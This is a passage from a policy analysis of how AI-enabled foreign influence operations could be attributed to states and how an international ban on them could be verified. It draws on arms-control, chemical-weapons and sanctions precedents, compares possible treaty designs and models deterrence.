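Prosecutors would face the same choice with an AI-enabled operation if their best evidence were an intercepted call. Prompts and payment records would be easier to use, because a company can hand them over under a warrant and an employee can explain them in court without endangering an informant.

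### The standards compared

The table sets the main responses against the evidence that investigators can usually get today.

| Response | Standard | Typical evidence now available | Does it suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | The company's own rules | Shared devices, phone numbers and payments; prompts that ask for fake personas | Usually, because the company does not have to identify a client |
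| Publicly blaming a state | No binding standard; a UN norm says accusations should be substantiated | Platform and AI company findings, sometimes with intelligence | Often for the country of origin; less often for the government |
| EU sanctions | A sufficiently solid factual basis for at least one adequate reason | Company findings, press investigations and, in a few cases, internal files | Probably for the SDA; not for a network traced only to "individuals in Russia" |
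| British or American sanctions | Reasonable grounds to suspect, or reason to believe | The same, plus classified intelligence | More often than in the EU |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular defendant | Account records, prompts, payments and witnesses | Sometimes for a defendant within reach; rarely for operators abroad or where the proof is secret |
| Countermeasures | No agreed standard of proof, but the state must be right about both the culprit and the breach | Intelligence and company findings | Rarely, and the breach is often as doubtful as the culprit |
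| Judgment of the International Court of Justice | Convincing proof, and fully conclusive proof for the gravest charges | Public traces, with few documents showing instructions for a particular operation | Almost never without internal orders or an admission |

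## Whether an international ban could be verified

Investigators of influence operations rarely have the proof that the International Court of Justice would demand. A treaty could set a lower standard of proof and appoint its own investigators, but its members would still need to verify that the others were complying.

### How much verification is enough

During the arms talks of the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The Soviet Union might hide a few missiles, but the United States would notice a dangerous build-up. The Reagan administration wanted to catch lesser violations too, because letting a rival break treaties at will harms a country politically. In practice, officials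 defended treaties in similar terms under both standards, and neither required catching every violation.

Inspectors also need a treaty that separates permitted from forbidden activity. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited American and Russian nuclear warheads without defining which warheads counted. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side declared a number that the other could not confirm. A ban on "disinformation" would probably have the same defect.

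Satellites can photograph the factories and bases that missiles need, but the 200 Harbour accounts can be run from a few phones in a rented room. The nearest equivalent to a satellite picture is the platform's log-in records, which belong to a private company, often in a third country.

### What would count as a significant violation

Nobody can say how many fake accounts posing as fishermen would change a vote, whereas arms negotiators can estimate how many extra missiles would change the military balance. The Regulatory Review cites research from late 2025 in which AI chatbots changed voters' views substantially more than traditional political advertising did. But talking with a chatbot is very different from scrolling past a comment, so this result does not show that the Harbour posts worked.

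A treaty could use an operation's reach as a proxy for its effect. The Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses, rates operations by how many platforms they reach, whether mainstream media pick them up and whether they provoke a policy response. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale misses operations that don't need a wide audience, such as those that build relationships within a community. A fake persona who befriended a dozen legislators' assistants would rank near the bottom of the scale but might have more effect than all 200 Harbour accounts.

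Significance would be easier to define by what the operators did. For example, a treaty could cover any network that has more than 100 fake accounts, spends more than $50,000 or gives voters a false polling date. Investigators can count accounts and money without measuring anyone's opinions. But operators could split a network into several smaller ones, which are also harder to detect.

Inspectors would also have far less time than they do with missiles, since the Harbour campaign lasts only six weeks.

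### Radio, chemical weapons and sanctions

The Deep Cuts Commission, a group that studies nuclear arms control, lists who decides whether an activity is illegal as one of the basic questions about verification. Three earlier arrangements assigned that decision differently.

The League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937) names 28 states that agreed in September 1936 to restrict radio propaganda. They promised to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited people elsewhere to acts against internal order or security. They also promised to stop those that harmed international understanding through statements that the people responsible knew, or should have known, were incorrect. Anyone with a receiver could collect the evidence, but the convention provided for no inspectors and set no standard of proof. Each government had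 to regulate its own stations. If diplomacy failed, a dispute could go to arbitration or an international court.

The states whose broadcasts caused most concern had little reason to join the convention. Germany was not among the 28 signatories. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported that Italy withdrew its delegation just before the signing, Hungary did not sign, and the Soviet Union signed with reservations. Britain and France left the convention in the 1980s.

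Modern negotiators could copy one feature of the convention. It required a state to stop forbidden broadcasts from its territory no matter who had paid for them, so a complainant had to prove only where the transmitter was. A similar rule would let a victim ask Russia to stop a network that Meta had traced to "individuals in Russia", without proving that the Kremlin had ordered it. It would also make France and Spain responsible for freelancers with Russian clients, and Bulgaria responsible for one Ukrainian expatriate. Location would be harder to prove than it was for broadcasts, however, because an operator can disguise it with a VPN far more easily than anyone could disguise a radio mast.

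The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has gone much further by naming culprits. In June 2018 a majority of its member states voted to let it identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, as Meier (2018) explains in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*. The UN Security Council had let an earlier investigation lapse. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called attempts to revive that investigation outside the Council "illegitimate", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

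The OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) limits the team to attacks in Syria for which a separate fact-finding mission has already found that a chemical weapon was used or probably used. There were at least 39 such attacks. An earlier investigation had assigned responsibility for six, and the team chose nine others to investigate first.

The team names a culprit if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe they were involved, a lower standard than a criminal court's. It cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, convict individuals or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. It gives its reports to the OPCW's members and the UN Secretary-General, and supplies information to investigators who prepare criminal cases.

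Meeting even this standard takes a lot of work. From March 2024 to December 2025, the team investigated a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita. OPCW (2026) reports that the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, assessed 53 witness statements and used data from 13 samples. It also used chemical evidence to test whether someone had staged the scene. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, but it published this finding more than nine years after the attack. Syria gave the team full access to the country only after President Assad fled in December 2024.

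The team could still examine the cylinder because the OPCW had stored its remains since 2017, whereas a platform might have deleted the Harbour accounts' log-in records within months.

The team's findings slowly led to political consequences. After its first report, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. In 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. By early 2026 the team had attributed six attacks to Assad's forces, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

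The OPCW's division of labour would suit influence operations. One team could establish that a network was covert and coordinated, and another could then try to establish who was behind it. If the second team failed, the first team's finding would still justify closing the accounts.

UN sanctions panels are more vulnerable because the Security Council can end them. PISM's *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* describes how the Council created a panel of eight independent experts in 2009 to help monitor sanctions on North Korea. Like other UN panels, it could not force anyone to cooperate, and its experts had to rely on documents and sources they could corroborate.

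On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep it and China abstained (Associated Press, 2024). Weeks earlier, the panel had said it was investigating reported arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). Nebenzia accused the panel of spreading "biased information" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN lost its main means of checking compliance with them.

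A body that investigated influence operations would soon have to examine permanent members of the Security Council. If it needed the Council's approval every year, the first permanent member it reported on might veto its renewal. The OPCW's team has continued despite Russia's opposition because no single OPCW member can veto it.

### Four possible bans

How much inspectors could verify would depend mostly on what the treaty prohibited. The table compares four possible bans.

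| What the treaty bans | What inspectors would examine | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written political content | Watermarks, detector scores and AI companies' logs | Short comments, rewritten text and the output of most open-weight models |
| Covert state personas | Log-ins, phone numbers, payments and prompts, then evidence of who gave the orders | Networks traced only to a country, and real people paid to post under their own names |
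| Covert interference in election periods | The same records, which platforms could preserve in advance, and false claims about voting | Campaigns that finish early or have nothing to do with an election |
| Hiring contractors for covert influence work | Contracts, invoices, bank transfers and staff | Work by a government's own employees, and contracts that mention only "public relations" |

A ban on AI-written political content would prohibit much that deceives nobody, such as a fisherman using a chatbot to translate his objection to a naval base or a politician's speechwriter drafting with AI. A rival state could still lawfully pay 50 people to write fake comments by hand. Verification would be inadequate because inspectors would find thousands of harmless violations and miss some serious ones.

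A ban on covert state personas would address the problem more directly, but inspectors would still have to connect each network to a state. The treaty could partly avoid this by adding a territorial duty like the one in the 1936 convention. A state notified of a network on its territory would have, say, 30 days to stop it. If the same operators were still posting two months later, the state would have broken the treaty whether or not it had hired them. However, the state could close one contractor's office and let the staff reopen under another name.

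An election-period ban would let inspectors prepare for a known date, and platforms could preserve records before anyone complained. But if the protected period lasted 30 days, the Harbour network's first 12 days of posts would be lawful. Operators could also build an audience in the unprotected months. The suspected Chinese personas in Taiwan's local elections began with posts about food and animals, which no election rule would cover. Investigators would probably finish most cases after polling day, so this ban would mainly help justify later penalties.

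A ban on hiring contractors would produce the most durable evidence. Invoices and bank records outlast deleted accounts, and they are equally useful whether a person or a chatbot wrote the posts. The ban would also cover operations that don't use fake personas. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz* describes an alleged scheme in which the Russian broadcaster RT sent $10 million through a company called Tenet Media to conservative YouTubers who were already making the kind of divisive videos RT wanted. A ban on AI content or false personas would not have covered this scheme, but investigators could trace the payments.

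Governments might respond to a ban by using their own intelligence officers instead of marketing firms. That would remove one legal obstacle to attribution, since the officers' acts automatically count as acts of the state. But officers are less likely than a firm's employees to leak files over unpaid wages. The ban would also have to exempt open lobbying, or it would forbid ordinary diplomacy.

### Who would collect the evidence

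Earlier proposals for an independent body to attribute cyberattacks failed largely because governments held the best evidence and did not want to share it. Companies hold much of the evidence about influence operations, so an attribution body would need a legal right to request their records. Only the countries where the companies operate can grant that right. The body would also need to show the accused its main evidence and give them time to answer, because otherwise its reports would be no easier to test than a platform's.

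Some researchers would rather start with monitoring. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* proposes an AI Influence Observatory. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to data, but The Regulatory Review notes that no American framework requires the same.

With enough access, an observatory could measure what platforms leave out of their reports. Suppose it drew 10,000 accounts at random, investigated each one thoroughly and found that 20 belonged to covert networks. If the platform had caught 12 of the 20, it was missing about 40 per cent of covert accounts. The observatory could also count how many genuine accounts in the sample the platform had wrongly removed. The estimates would be rough with only 20 covert accounts in the sample, but Meta and OpenAI have not published any such estimates.

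An AI company's logs are useful only if they still exist when investigators request them. If a watermark showed that Claude had written some of the Harbour posts, a court could order Anthropic to preserve the matching conversations and payment details. Investigators would have more evidence if every company had to keep all prompts for several years, because they often discover an operation months after it began. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political doubts, and a hostile government or a thief could exploit an archive of those conversations. Targeted orders are a better compromise, even though they sometimes come too late. Neither approach would capture prompts typed into an open-weight model on a private machine.

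Foreign courts would have trouble enforcing such orders. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which covers cooperation on electronic evidence, might eventually help, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries have signed it and only three have ratified it. The United States, where many of the companies are based, has not signed.

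Sharing technical indicators is the cheapest option, and companies already do it. A common list of suspicious domains and payment details would help small platforms that cannot afford their own investigators, but it would also spread mistakes. If a fisherman's website were listed by mistake, he could lose his accounts on a dozen services at once, so each entry would need a named source and a way to appeal.

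The machinery for verifying a ban could also help governments pursue their critics. A platform often can't tell whether an anonymous account belongs to a foreign operative or a local dissident without investigating who runs it. Russia's proposed UN convention on information security calls for mechanisms to ensure "de-anonymization", according to CFR, an American foreign policy research group. CFR suspects that Russia wants to legitimise domestic surveillance, and notes that the proposal does not mention human rights law.

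Suppose the Harbour government accused a local pacifist of working for the rival state. An attribution body could check the pacifist's account and tell the government only that it had found no foreign link. If the body also handed over the account's phone number, the government could identify any critic by making an accusation.

### How likely punishment has to be

Adequate verification also depends on deterrence. Suppose an operation is worth 10 to the state that runs it and the penalty would cost that state 50, in the same arbitrary units. The state keeps the 10 even if it is punished. If it weighs only the expected costs and benefits, the ban will deter it when

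chance of punishment × penalty > benefit.

The chance of punishment must therefore be more than 10/50, or 20 per cent.

Punishment requires someone to notice the operation, investigators to meet the standard of proof, and governments to act on the finding. Suppose investigators notice 60 per cent of operations and have "reasonable grounds" to blame a state in half of those cases, and governments act on 80 per cent of those findings. The chance of punishment is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, which is just enough.

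If the treaty required proof beyond reasonable doubt, investigators might meet that standard in only 15 per cent of the cases they noticed. The chance of punishment would fall to 7.2 per cent and the expected penalty to 3.6. To deter the state again, governments would have to raise the penalty from 50 to about 139.

A weak penalty undermines deterrence just as weak proof does. If the penalty were 20, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter the operation, so even the lower standard of proof would not be enough. If the penalty were 8, the operation would be worth running even if punishment were certain.

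The lowest standard of proof is not necessarily the best, because a state gains less from obeying the ban if it may be punished anyway. Deterrence depends on how much running an operation raises the state's risk of punishment. If "reasonable grounds" led governments to punish a law-abiding state 6 per cent of the time, running an operation would add only 18 percentage points to that risk, less than the 20 needed.

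Platforms can help by reducing the benefit to the state. If they closed the network early enough to cut its value from 10 to 3, a chance of punishment above 6 per cent would deter the state. The 7.2 per cent chance under the strict standard would then be enough, and the platforms would not need to find out who was responsible.

The numbers are invented, but weak penalties are a real problem. The EU's sanctions on the Social Design Agency's caricaturists may hurt the caricaturists but have little effect on the officials who commission their work. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar complaint from the Cold War, when many analysts thought the United States would not respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them.

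### Governments want different bans

Governments could discuss a ban in a new permanent UN forum, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls it the Global Mechanism on digital technologies and international security. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists disinformation and state proxies among the main concerns there.

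The UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security is unlikely to produce a ban soon. It decides by consensus, which in practice gives any state a veto, and its members still disagree about whether they need new binding rules, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, and any single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. This is a bad sign for verification, which would depend heavily on companies and researchers. The forum's two working groups are due to first meet on 7–11 December 2026, but their subjects are technical assistance and threats to critical infrastructure.

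Russia has sought a treaty for years. In May 2023 it submitted its concept for a convention, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria as co-sponsors, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security* (2023). The concept is based on sovereign equality and non-interference in internal affairs, and DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, acknowledges that it includes verification mechanisms. Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that attends the talks. In November Russia also proposed international liability for criminal uses of AI, according to Antipov's *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (2026).

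China has made similar proposals. It joined Russia in submitting a code of conduct for information security to the UN in 2011. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

Taken literally, such language would forbid Doppelgänger, but it could also forbid a foreign radio station from interviewing an opposition leader, or a foundation from paying for an independent newspaper. Western governments have some reason to fear this reading. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia wanted the UN cybercrime treaty to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text covers hacking and fraud. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, and Propp sees it as another opening for Russia's efforts to control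 information.

According to The Regulatory Review, the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech in the United States, and courts have been sceptical of disclosure rules that discourage protected speech. A law that applied only to people secretly paid by foreign governments would probably stand a better chance in court than one that covered all AI-written political content. But the current administration is moving away from regulation. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that require bots to identify themselves.

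In 2025 the United States also closed or cut back government units that tracked foreign influence. Jankowicz says attacks on the State Department's Global Engagement Center and the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center amounted to unilateral disarmament. She is not neutral, since in 2022 she led a Homeland Security board on disinformation that opponents called a "Ministry of Truth", although she says it had no operational authority. The administration accused the Global Engagement Center of helping to censor Americans. Loose labels can harm ordinary users, as Hamilton 68 showed, but clearer standards of evidence would have addressed that problem without closing the units.

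The closures matter for verification because parties to arms treaties collect most of their evidence themselves. Other American agencies can still investigate influence operations, as the FBI did with Doppelgänger, but fewer officials are now assigned to detect them.

European governments could agree to a treaty without Russia, China or the United States. The Council of Europe, which is considering a convention on foreign information manipulation, expelled Russia in 2022. A European treaty could not bind Russia, but it could require members to preserve evidence for each other and to prosecute people on their own territory who secretly work for foreign governments. It would then apply to the freelancers in France and Spain, if investigators could prove who their client was and that the freelancers knew this.
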